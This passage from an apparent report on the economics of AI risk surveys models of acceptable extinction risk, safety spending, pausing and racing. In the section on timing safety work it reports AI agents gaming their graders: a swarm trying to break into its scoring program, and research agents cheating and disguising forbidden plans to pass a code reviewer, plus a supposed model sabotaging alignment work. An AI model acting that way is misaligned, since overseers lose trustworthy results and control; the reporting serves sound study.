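and society should stop when v reaches g/h. Suppose that g is 10% and h is 1%. Society should then run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

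The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly the value of extra money falls as a person consumes more. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 only when c is e⁴, or about 55. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57.

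| γ | Consumption when society should stop | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Society should therefore accept either a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a one-in-fifty chance from the same technology, depending on γ, which describes people's tastes. The yearly risk, h, matters just as much. If h is 2%, g/h is only 5, which is less than the value of a year of life (6), so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. The same is true for any h above 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones writes that his two risk figures are "completely made up".

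In this model, poorer people should accept more risk. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. At a yearly risk of 2%, that person would want to run the AI for more than five years, while the average American would not want to run it at all. A single worldwide decision would therefore either expose rich people to a risk they would reject or keep poor people in poverty.

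### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's other model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. These are the highest risks he finds acceptable:

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
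| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. For example, if γ is 2 and a year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 6, a year with infinite consumption has a utility of only 7. Risking today's life for that gain makes sense only if the chance of losing it is below 1/7, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would bring part of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

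Longer lives don't lose their value in this way, since a second century of life can be worth about as much as the first. If γ is 2, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 26% for doubled lifespans with no extra growth, so nearly all of the 29% in the table comes from longer lives. If a safer AI system could also double lifespans, the extra growth from a more dangerous one would justify a risk of only about 4%.

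Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. The rise to 91% partly reflects an assumption that birth rates stay constant, so lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

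Like Bostrom's 97%, these limits compare adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. Its author later found an error in the code, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not.

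Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues should therefore set a lower maximum risk of extinction than the model gives.

### What share of GDP should go to safety?

Even if companies build AI anyway, governments can pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the problem with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the spread of a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

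Let s be the share of income that people spend on safety. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious guess, so a 1% rise in spending would cut the risk by a hundredth of one percent. He takes the risk of extinction to be 1%, and $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption per person. The calculation is

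0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or roughly 1.8% of GDP. It gives no weight to future generations.

In Jones's fuller model, the best policy is to spend much more, 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The model assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little.

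The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to derive it. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. At $10 million a life, a fall of 0.33 percentage points in the risk of death is worth only $33,000. In his equation, Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

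If so, counting the cost of all ten years is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% would be right for a risk of 10% instead of 1%, and a risk of 5% would justify spending about 8% of GDP. At a risk of 1%, no spending would be worthwhile on the fuller model's assumptions, while the simple calculation would support spending 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years instead of 1.8%. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably too high as well.

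This correction weakens the case for spending, but much less for a large risk than for a small one. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those figures should still want to spend a substantial share of GDP. Counting future generations raises that share further. In Jones's model, valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

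Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider such analysis a better guide for democracies than concern for the far future, which could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

### How much do people spend now?

Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Estimates of actual spending are much rougher. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that it is less than a thousandth of what it should be. Given the post's lowest recommended figure of $290 billion, that implies actual spending of less than $290 million. The post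 is a pseudonymous summary written with help from AI, so it is weak evidence.

Ord put worldwide spending on reducing all existential risks at about $100 million in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, think this is probably a great underestimate of the full cost of safety, because it leaves out the consumption people give up to regulation and much of the work that also prevents smaller disasters. A count of research grants would also leave out the computing power that OpenAI uses to monitor its own models.

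The gap is probably still large. Even the corrected 0.18% of American GDP is about $56 billion a year, almost 200 times the $290 million implied by the forum post. If actual spending were ten times the post's figure, it would still be only about a twentieth of the $56 billion.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The one-third figure doesn't come from a cost-benefit model, and it would equal Jones's $310 billion only if those budgets totalled $930 billion. The advantage of using a share of the budget is that safety spending would grow automatically with spending on AI capabilities.

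Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A tax would also address the externality Bengio describes, since developers now bear little of the risk they create.

### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that safety and growth are not always in conflict. They distinguish the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous every year they exist. If later inventions will make the world safer, reaching them sooner means fewer years of danger.

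Suppose the world must pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is 4.9%. Stopping partway would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually makes extinction nearly certain.

This argument works only if the danger eventually fades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting that is economic. In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and governments choose the fraction x that they actually consume. The rest goes to safety, either as direct spending or through bans on risky products. The yearly risk is

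h = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk, and giving up consumption lowers it. A poor society gives up nothing, because its people badly need the goods. A rich one gives up more and more, because its people gain little from extra goods and have long, comfortable lives to lose. The risk therefore rises at first and then falls, which economists call a Kuznets curve.

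Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise the curve doesn't fall fast enough. A high γ makes people reluctant to gamble on more growth in Jones's model, and willing to buy safety once they are rich in this one. Both happen because extra money is worth less to people the more they have.

In the main example, the risk to humanity's survival is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of danger.

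This gain is modest. On the same figures, halting all technology for ten years would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.65 points. The halt would still raise that chance overall if it gave researchers time to reduce the danger from AI by one percentage point. Pausing AI alone should do less harm to the chance of survival, because work on vaccines and other protective technologies could continue.

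### When faster growth makes things worse

The argument assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen if they don't. Suppose the yearly risk is A_t / (1 + t)², where A_t is the level of technology after t years and the denominator represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero, because the yearly risk falls too slowly.

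Similarly, advocates of pacing fear that AI systems will improve much faster than the laws and research meant to control them. The model therefore supports faster progress in general more strongly than faster progress in AI capabilities alone.

The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it, as it would if the first superintelligence either went wrong at once or was safe from then on. Suppose doubling the speed of development multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. Development then takes half as many years, so the cumulative risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If hurried researchers make enough extra mistakes that ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative risk. Stopping completely would then be safest, but people would give up all the technology's potential benefits.

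Governments could respond to faster development with stricter safety measures, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this can make speed safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But their model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works this way, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

Their most doubtful assumption is that governments choose the best safety policy, or eventually will. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that an AI's values could become fixed before people realise that growth is increasing the danger, in which case wealth would come too late to help.

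According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that the risk in an earlier version came from consumption, when technology seems more likely to cause the worst dangers. The 2024 version answers much of this objection by making the risk depend directly on technology. But it doesn't show that real governments will spend more on safety as their countries get richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth makes the world safer in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high, though growth faster than that would still increase the risk.

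### Learning whether a technology is harmful

In all these models, society knows the risk. Other models address how fast to adopt a technology while people are still learning how risky it is. The best pace depends on whether they learn as time passes, for example through research, or only by using the technology.

Suppose that a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 100, and a 20% chance of being harmful. Harm costs 300 if nobody can undo it and 10 if they can withdraw the technology quickly. A year's delay reduces all gains and losses by 5%. A trial lasts a year, causes a tenth of the harm and shows whether the technology is safe. The expected values, ignoring any small gains during the trial, are:

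| Policy | Harm is permanent | Harm is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | 20 | 78 |
| Run a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale | 70 | 76 |
| Wait a year, if research alone reveals the harm | 76 | 76 |
| Wait a year, if only use reveals the harm | 19 | 74 |

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies a case close to the third row. Society learns about the danger over time, and businesses that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back after a disaster. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as years without a disaster make people more confident that it is safe. If the harm is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage.

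In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2025) reaches a different conclusion because he assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. They then learn little by waiting, and wider use reveals problems sooner. His case for speed is strongest when adoption can be reversed, as in the right-hand column of the table, so it applies much better to a chatbot like Tessa than to an open-weight model that could help someone make a virus.

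*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to expand a technology that it can't later scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if things go well or suffer less if they go badly. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants.

The solution is a cap on how far the company may expand at each date. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives and holds it in place when the evidence is bad. The company faces no penalty below the cap and may never exceed it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result across all the knowledge and motives the company might have.

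The cap works because a company that cares less about harm than society does will usually want to expand up to it. If the company chooses to go slower, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution helps everyone else. A tax could make a slowdown less informative, because the company might stop for financial reasons when the technology is safe. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the cap is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

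The result still holds if waiting gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe. A cap that changes with the evidence resembles OpenAI's staged release of Astra's cyber features, except that OpenAI sets its own limits. But the proof covers one company and one regulator, not a race between several companies, and the regulator must be able to see how far the technology has expanded and enforce the cap. The theorem also doesn't determine how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator needs to estimate the technology's benefits and dangers and have some idea of how quickly evidence will arrive.

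### What the models leave unmeasured

In most of these models, a single planner or regulator weighs gains against harm for society as a whole. In Jones's models, growth raises everyone's consumption, so everyone has access to the benefits. If AI's profits went mainly to a few rich people, who gain little from extra consumption, growth would justify even less risk.

All of the models take the danger from AI as an input instead of measuring it. In Jones's first model, yearly risks of 1% and 2% lead to opposite advice, and opinion surveys can't distinguish between the two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's total risk at 0.1% a year to match a figure published in 2007, long before today's AI systems existed.

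None of them measures how much safety spending reduces risk, either. Jones tries assumptions ranging from almost useless to highly effective, and the best level of spending varies from nothing to more than 20% of GDP. Evidence on how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk would narrow that range more than a better theory of growth would.

Economists have estimated γ and the value of a life from choices about ordinary incomes and small risks, such as how much extra pay people want for a dangerous job. The models apply those estimates to 55-fold increases in wealth and to the death of everyone at once.

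## Does safety work have to be done now?

A government that decided to spend 1% of GDP on AI safety would still have to choose when to spend it. Research done today protects every later model, but researchers in a few years will have stronger models to study and better research tools. The best timing depends on how productive safety research is now and whether it will become more productive as models improve.

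### The case for starting early

Suppose a company will release five models, each twice as dangerous as the one before, with risks of disaster of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%. A discovery that cuts the risk of every later model by a tenth lowers the total risk by about 0.31 percentage points if it comes before the first model, but by only 0.16 points if it comes just before the last. Research done that late therefore has to be about twice as productive to do as much good. The gap is only twofold because the last model carries about half of the total risk.

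Some research also takes time that later spending can't replace. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Institutions also take time to build. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) recommends testing a rule now that requires companies to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety research, so that auditors learn how to enforce it. If governments wait to act until AI fully automates software engineering, they may recognise that milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones.

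Early mistakes can also be hard to reverse. A capable model with the wrong aims could sabotage the research meant to correct it, or train its successor to share those aims. Researchers who wanted AI's help with fixing the problem would then be relying on the same model that caused it.

### The case for waiting

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the science of understanding what happens inside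 a model).

His critics doubt that a year or two is enough. Lifland doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence that soon, even with AI's help. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the industry's best practice badly inadequate for superintelligence.

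Another reason to expect later research to be more productive is that deploying models reveals faults that theory misses. Researchers had long known that an AI system might pursue a high score instead of doing its task. In the July hack, OpenAI's agents did this as a group. Some sacrificed themselves for the others, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded it. The incident helped convince Amodei that developers should slow down.

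Learning this way becomes more dangerous as models improve. The July hack did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Developers can avoid some of this danger by learning from the models they already have. The simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project would stop companies from improving their best models and make them use all their computing power to serve customers. People would keep finding faults in existing models while no stronger ones appeared.

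In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently later if the need becomes clear. Preparing early is sensible for work such as training auditors, which is slow but does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Postponing restrictions fails if the need for them becomes clear only after something irreversible has happened.

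### Can AI do the research itself?

If AI can do alignment research, delaying safety work looks more attractive, because the work will become faster and cheaper. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI can do such research. They built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them correct ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, invented facts, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

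For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each described a proposed training method in a short paper before seeing any results, then used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the new model, and the agents shared their results before trying again. The rules forbade them to train the model on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

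The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method had to improve the model on every test. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

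For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods that did well on that test also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

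Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed its code. None of the reported methods came from cheating. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might not be caught.

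In a more realistic test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the unfinished model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do this work.

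The experiment supports leaving some safety work to later AI systems, but only on failures that people already know how to measure. New or rare failures often have no test, so an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

The agents also depended heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a technique published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though a single run is weak evidence. So even if a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, safety research that year was useful. Work now on tests for failures that nobody can yet measure is probably useful too.

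### A cap on risk and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how productive safety research has to be for a government to limit both danger and delay. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months.

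The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control of AI. Some of the risk comes from operating an AI model and grows with every month of use. The rest comes from each step to a stronger AI model. Safety knowledge reduces both risks in proportion and protects all later AI models.

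The regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed 4.92% for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no new ability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The limit is 12 months because a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan estimates how productive safety research is by working backwards from a guess by the AI Futures Project that a well-run cap on risk could lower the chance of disaster from 75% to about 40%. He treats this drop as the result of a one-year pause with safety research at its usual 5% share. The figures fit if each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which leaves about 36% of that hazard after a year.

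Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would be 2.82 a month, enough to cause a disaster within a month 94% of the time. Research has to reduce this to the cap:

2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57 ≈ 2^5.8

That is about 5.8 halvings. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

The regulator has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17/30) as productive as Gan estimates, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

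The laboratory also needs computing power to develop its models, so 57% may not be enough. Gan proposes that it spend the first year entirely on safety. By then its computing power has quadrupled, and it can repeat the original 18 months of development with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. The other 87.5% stays in safety research. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate.

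At that level the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. This comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% assumes more productive research. Gan's equations give 8% against about 88% if both cases use the lower productivity, and 2% against 75% if both use the higher.

Customers lose 13% of the five-year value of AI services, all of it in the first 30 months, when they get nothing. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as estimated, a different version would reduce the loss to 4.1% and leave a risk of 8%.

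A shorter lead makes the promises harder to keep. The 12-month row below is Gan's, and the others apply his formulas to different leads:

| Longest permitted delay | Productivity any policy needs, relative to Gan's estimate | Productivity that is enough if the laboratory learns first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 86% | 120% |
| 8 months | 66% | 82% |
| 12 months | 57% | 69% |
| 24 months | 41% | 48% |

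So if a theft cut the leader's margin from eight months to two, learning first would fail even if safety research were as productive as Gan estimates.

### How far to trust the figures

Gan's paper is a November 2026 preprint. Its inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, which the group offered "for the sake of example". Nobody has measured safety productivity. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra, simulations and editing, and says he checked its work.

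One of his own assumptions matters as much as the borrowed ones. At the estimated productivity, his policy leaves a 2% risk, while the AI Futures Project expected its cap on risk to leave about 40%, though both would delay AI by about a year. The difference comes from his assumption that a laboratory learns 2.7 times as fast when it spends all its computing power on safety instead of 5%. That is a modest return on 20 times the computing power, but the true return could be even lower, and probably is if Lifland is right that making the risk very small takes many years.

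The cap is loose, since a laboratory that stayed exactly at it for 30 months would run a 77% risk of disaster. Gan's policy carries a much lower risk only because its hazard stays well below the cap until near the end.

The policy is also less worthwhile if AI is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the policy would remove nearly all of it but still reduce services by 13%, which would not be worthwhile over five years. For benefits that last for decades, the loss is roughly one year of delay. That delay is worthwhile if the value of those benefits falls by 1% a year, but it cancels the whole gain if the value falls by 5% a year.

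### An early pause or a late one

The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in AI's development, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI systems can help with safety. Bostrom's assumed burst of safety progress once superintelligence exists points the same way. In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the best time for a year's pause is right at the start. He then lets research on the final models be three times as productive, or lets half of the early knowledge become useless by the end:

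| Research on the final models | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
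| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only if both changes apply, and even then by only about three points. Pausing too late is a bigger mistake. In the main scenario, an extra month of pause does more harm than good after month 16.7 of the 18, because the laboratory must keep operating a model that is already dangerous.

These results make it important to know how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. The methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging. But adding weights to the same kind of model is a much smaller change than going from an automated programmer to a system that outperforms every expert.

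Time in Gan's model starts when AI fully automates software engineering, so "early" doesn't mean December 2026. The AI Futures Project's members give median dates for that automation between 2027 and 2030. They agree on slowing down sharply at that point. Some think starting to slow down today would clearly be good, while others expect little or no benefit from it.

### Whose computing power should pay for safety?

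Safety research doesn't have to delay new models. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper, compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, new models arrive on time, but people get less service from the current ones. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new model, but everyone waits longer for the improvements.

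Whether safety work should take chips from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips once that research is finished. If customers can use them immediately, finishing on time is valuable, and safety work should take chips from customers. If finishing would raise the value of the services customers use by less than 34%, capability research should give up chips too. But chips installed for training might not suit customers well. In one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. When capability research takes that much, slowing it sacrifices less than taking chips from customers.

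When customers bear the loss, Gan finds that they should give up the largest share of their services' value at the beginning. Knowledge gained early protects more models, and customers lose less while computing power is scarce and the models are weaker. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Rules that also slow capability research reduce the risk by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss to customers.

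Safety work can therefore achieve a lot without delaying any new ability. But a 51% risk is still far too high for almost anyone, and reaching the much lower figures in Gan's other paper requires a delay.

### Protective technologies first

Moving computing power from customers to safety changes the order in which technologies arrive. Gan calls this a quantitative form of "differential technological development". That idea, associated with Bostrom, is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

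Suppose a cheap way to engineer a deadly virus will exist in 10 years and a reliable defence in 12, and each year between the two carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Developing the defence two years sooner would avoid a risk of about 2%. Delaying the virus technology by two years would do the same, but might also delay medicines that come from the same research. People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can therefore still support faster work on the defence.

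In his November essay, Amodei expects AI itself to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies could slow their capability research while rushing to improve computer security, and that they might end up with a larger lead over China because China would find it harder to steal their work.

Protective and dangerous work often overlap. A program that finds software flaws can help either a defender or an attacker, and safety research can also make models more capable. Companies understand their own research better than regulators do, so they could label capability work as safety. The AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the results and most of the code from their required safety research. A company that used that research to improve its models would then pay for all of the work but share the gains with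 its competitors. But companies might respond by keeping their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

Advocates of speed can also argue that the best defences will need the most capable models. That may be true of some defences, but OpenAI's agents found the Brotli flaw with existing models. Governments could use such models on many more protective projects before they need stronger ones.

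### The jump after a pause

Development can go faster after a pause if the number of chips keeps growing during it. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause leaves a laboratory with four times the computing power and doubles the speed of its research. If the laboratory pauses at the start and then returns to its usual division of computing power, his formulas imply that it does 18 months of work in 11, so the pause delays the final model by about five months. The laboratory also gets through the more dangerous half of the development in 2.1 months instead of 2.9, which leaves less time to notice that something is going wrong.

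The catch-up lowers the risk in Gan's model. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would reduce the chance of disaster by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend less time operating dangerous models. A pause that began after month 12.8 would increase that chance. Gan assumes that researchers who move twice as fast are no more likely to make a fatal mistake at each step. If haste makes them careless, the harm from the catch-up could outweigh the benefit of the pause.

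The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly with long international agreements. Countries could build up huge numbers of chips that they weren't using for AI development, and AI could then advance extremely fast if an agreement collapsed. The group has proposed a system of "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the danger. A pause in one country would probably be too short for as many unused chips to build up.

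wolajacy's fear that a pause would scare off investors points in the opposite direction. If the money disappeared, companies would buy fewer chips and the jump would be smaller. A pause is unlikely to cause both a collapse in funding and an enormous stock of unused chips, although engineers could still improve their methods and prepare training data in the meantime.

A regulator can prevent the jump by limiting capability research after the pause as well as during it. Gan's plan to learn first limits this research to 12.5% of computing power, so every new ability arrives exactly a year late. The regulator would have to enforce that limit for 18 months after development resumed, while the laboratory had enough idle computing power to work twice as fast.

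## Can one company or country slow down if its rivals do not?

A regulator can impose such a limit only on laboratories in its own country, and a laboratory that chooses to slow down does not oblige others to do the same. Advocates of speed therefore argue that caution only gives the lead, with its profits and influence, to somebody less careful. In that case, P in the first section's product would not rise, and people in the careful country could lose part of A if the new leader decided who may use its technology.

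### A race between two firms

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each firm has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and notes that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much a firm minds losing.

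Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6, both firms know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by choosing one below 0.2. Winning would then be worth at most 0.2 to the follower, because a disaster would be so likely. Losing is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the follower has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 60% risk of disaster.

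Now suppose the leader raises its safety level to 0.6. The follower can then win with a level just under 0.4. Winning at that level is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while losing is worth 0.3, so it overtakes. The risk of disaster is still about 60%, so the careful firm has lost the prize without making disaster less likely.

The highest safety level the leader can afford is its advantage divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is then:

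| Leader's advantage | Firms mind losing a lot (e = 1) | e = 0.5 | Firms hardly mind losing (e = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

A developer with a long lead can take the time to be careful, but it loses that lead if a thief copies its model. A "windfall clause", in which firms promise to give away much of any enormous profit, would reduce the risk that they skimp on safety, because each would lose less if a rival won.

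In this model, firms that know more about each other take more risks. If each firm's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and e is 1, the average risk of disaster is 50% when firms don't know anyone's capability, even their own, and 67% when they know everyone's. But each firm chooses only once, so it can't watch its rival and respond.

### When does self-interest slow a race?

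Firms can keep racing even when they all expect to lose from it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

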